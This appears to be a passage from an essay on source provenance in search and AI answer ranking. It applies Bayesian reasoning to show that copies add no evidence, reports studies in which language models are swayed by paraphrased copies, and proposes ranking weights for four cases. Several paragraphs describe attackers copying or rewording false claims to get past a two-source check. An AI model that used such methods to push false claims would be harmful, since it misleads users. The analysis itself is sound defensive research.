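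Defenders of an authenticity term can fairly reply that search already has gatekeepers, since site reputation favours established publishers over a witness's new blog. A tie-break that recognised the blog as the source would reduce that advantage, but a bonus for expensive credentials would increase it.

Letting users choose the weight would take some power from the platform, but most people never use such controls. On most platforms represented at the workshop, at most a few percent of users had done so. The default therefore decides what nearly everyone sees. It should be based on evidence of copying or deception, should not penalize AI assistance, and should never count a missing credential against an unknown creator. Some work could still be wrongly demoted, but the people most exposed to that risk would be safer under this rule than under a detector.

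### Ten versions of one report

Besides fairness to makers, provenance matters because ten rewrites of one report look like ten sources, although they may add no evidence.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explains why with a simple Bayesian argument. Suppose X reports that a bridge has collapsed, a claim called H, and then Y reports it too. The two reports together multiply the odds that H is true by

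[P(X reports H | H) / P(X reports H | not H)] × [P(Y reports H | X reports H, H) / P(Y reports H | X reports H, not H)]

If Y copies X without checking, Y is just as likely to repeat a false report as a true one. The second fraction is then 1, so Y's report adds no evidence. This holds even if Y copies only 40 percent of what X publishes, as long as a report's truth doesn't affect whether Y copies it.

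Suppose the collapse had a 20 percent chance of being true before any report, and that X is four times as likely to report it if it happened as if it didn't. X's report raises the chance to 50 percent. Three independent reports of the same quality would raise it to 94 percent, but ten rewrites of X's report would leave it at 50 percent.

Philosophers disagree about how generally Goldman's principle holds. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that it is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, discusses Jennifer Lackey's objection that someone may check a source before repeating it. If an editor would republish 80 percent of true reports and 60 percent of false ones, the editor's copy raises the probability that a collapse happened from 50 to 57 percent, while an independent report would raise it to 80 percent.

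Barnett answers that agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that it was unpredictable. If millions of people judge a chicken's sex by the same method and one person uses a different, equally reliable method, the millions count as one opinion. Automated rewriting is close to this extreme. A site that republishes everything on a topic will agree with its sources whatever they say, so its agreement is predictable.

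People are poor at making this correction. In four experiments reported in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), participants were as confident in a conclusion that came from one primary source as in one that came from several.

Language models make a related mistake, and rewriting seems to make it worse. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to yes-or-no questions. DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer to 76.5 percent of questions when the documents were paraphrases of one source, compared with 67.6 percent when they were distinct. The other three models showed the same pattern. When distinct documents did change an answer, though, it took fewer of them. For DeepSeek, it took an average of 1.52 distinct documents, compared with 2.01 paraphrases.

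*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to disagree, since it found that most models heavily discount exact repetitions. The wording probably explains the difference. In Metales and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76 percent of false claims after three identical reports and all of them after three differently worded ones. Different wording is a sensible clue that reports are independent when people write them, but generative AI makes it nearly useless because anyone can produce ten wordings in a minute.

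A better unit is a separate act of gathering evidence, which *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls an evidence root. Two reporters who interview different witnesses to the same fire supply two roots. A press release and all the articles that repeat it together supply one, and a summary of other outlets' reports adds none. Medicine has long used a similar rule. According to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), reviewers link all the publications from one clinical trial and count the trial once, while keeping useful details from each publication.

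However, counting roots is a poor entry test. Metales and colleagues simulated a system that accepted a claim only after two apparently separate sources had reported it. It rejected half of the true claims because they had only one source. It also accepted 57 percent of the false claims that an attacker had copied ten times. Their detector caught 92 percent of lightly edited copies, so the chance of missing at least one of the ten was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 percent. When the attacker reworded the copies, the system accepted every false claim.

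The safer use is to stop copies from adding weight. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Rahadi to estimate how many independent sources an answer has and to discount clusters of copies. A search engine could likewise show one version from each cluster and put the rest behind a link. This wouldn't expose two sites that had secretly agreed on the same lie, and Metales and colleagues have no solution to that either.

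Scoring each item on its own can't account for this, because the value of a second report depends on what the list already contains. The objections to an authenticity term are also weaker against this argument than against the others. It applies to human and AI copies alike, it doesn't require knowing which version came first, and paying the reporter would not make ten copies any more informative. For news and other factual questions, an aligned ranking needs at least this much provenance.

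### Four cases

*From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) argues that AI search should judge a source by the kind of information the query requires. The same principle can set the weight on provenance. No experiment has measured the weights below, so they are judgements based on what the person relies on.

| Request | What the person relies on | Weight on being first | Weight on being what it claims |
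|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Someone saw or checked the event | High | High |
| A recipe | The dish turns out well | Almost none | Low, unless it claims testing |
| A war photograph | A camera recorded this scene | Moderate | Decisive |
| Background music | The sound suits the moment | Almost none | Low, unless it imitates an artist |

Among versions of a breaking news story, the system should rank the most likely original first, then reports with their own evidence. The original is hard to replace and loses most of its value within days, so qv is high. But the system shouldn't hold a report back until a second source appears, because the first witness is often the only source for an hour. It should also be careful about attaching warnings. When Metales and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that several reports came from one source, the model rejected true claims about invented people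 as well as false ones.

A lentil soup recipe needs almost no protection for being first. Hundreds of others would do nearly as well, so v is tiny, and a clearer rewrite should rank higher. The ranking should depend on whether the recipe works, and ratings from people who cooked it are better evidence of that than the author's identity. An invented claim that a cook tested the recipe is still deceptive. For home canning, where a wrong time or temperature can cause botulism, the ranking should give much more weight to a source that actually tested its recipes.

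A picture recommended as a war photograph must have been taken at the scene, however striking it looks. If an AI watermark contradicts the caption, the platform should stop recommending the picture as a photograph until someone has reviewed it. A missing credential should not trigger this. The system should also look for earlier appearances of the picture, in case it is genuine but comes from another war. People searching for examples of faked war photographs should still get the fakes, clearly labelled.

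Provenance should count least in ranking background music, with a default weight close to zero. Someone who asks for quiet piano while working relies on little except the sound, and a good generated track may serve as well as any other. The service should label generated tracks, offer a setting for listeners who care about provenance, and deal with fraud and musicians' pay through royalties. But if the same person asks for a singer by name, a generated imitation of that voice is the wrong result, even if it sounds pleasant.
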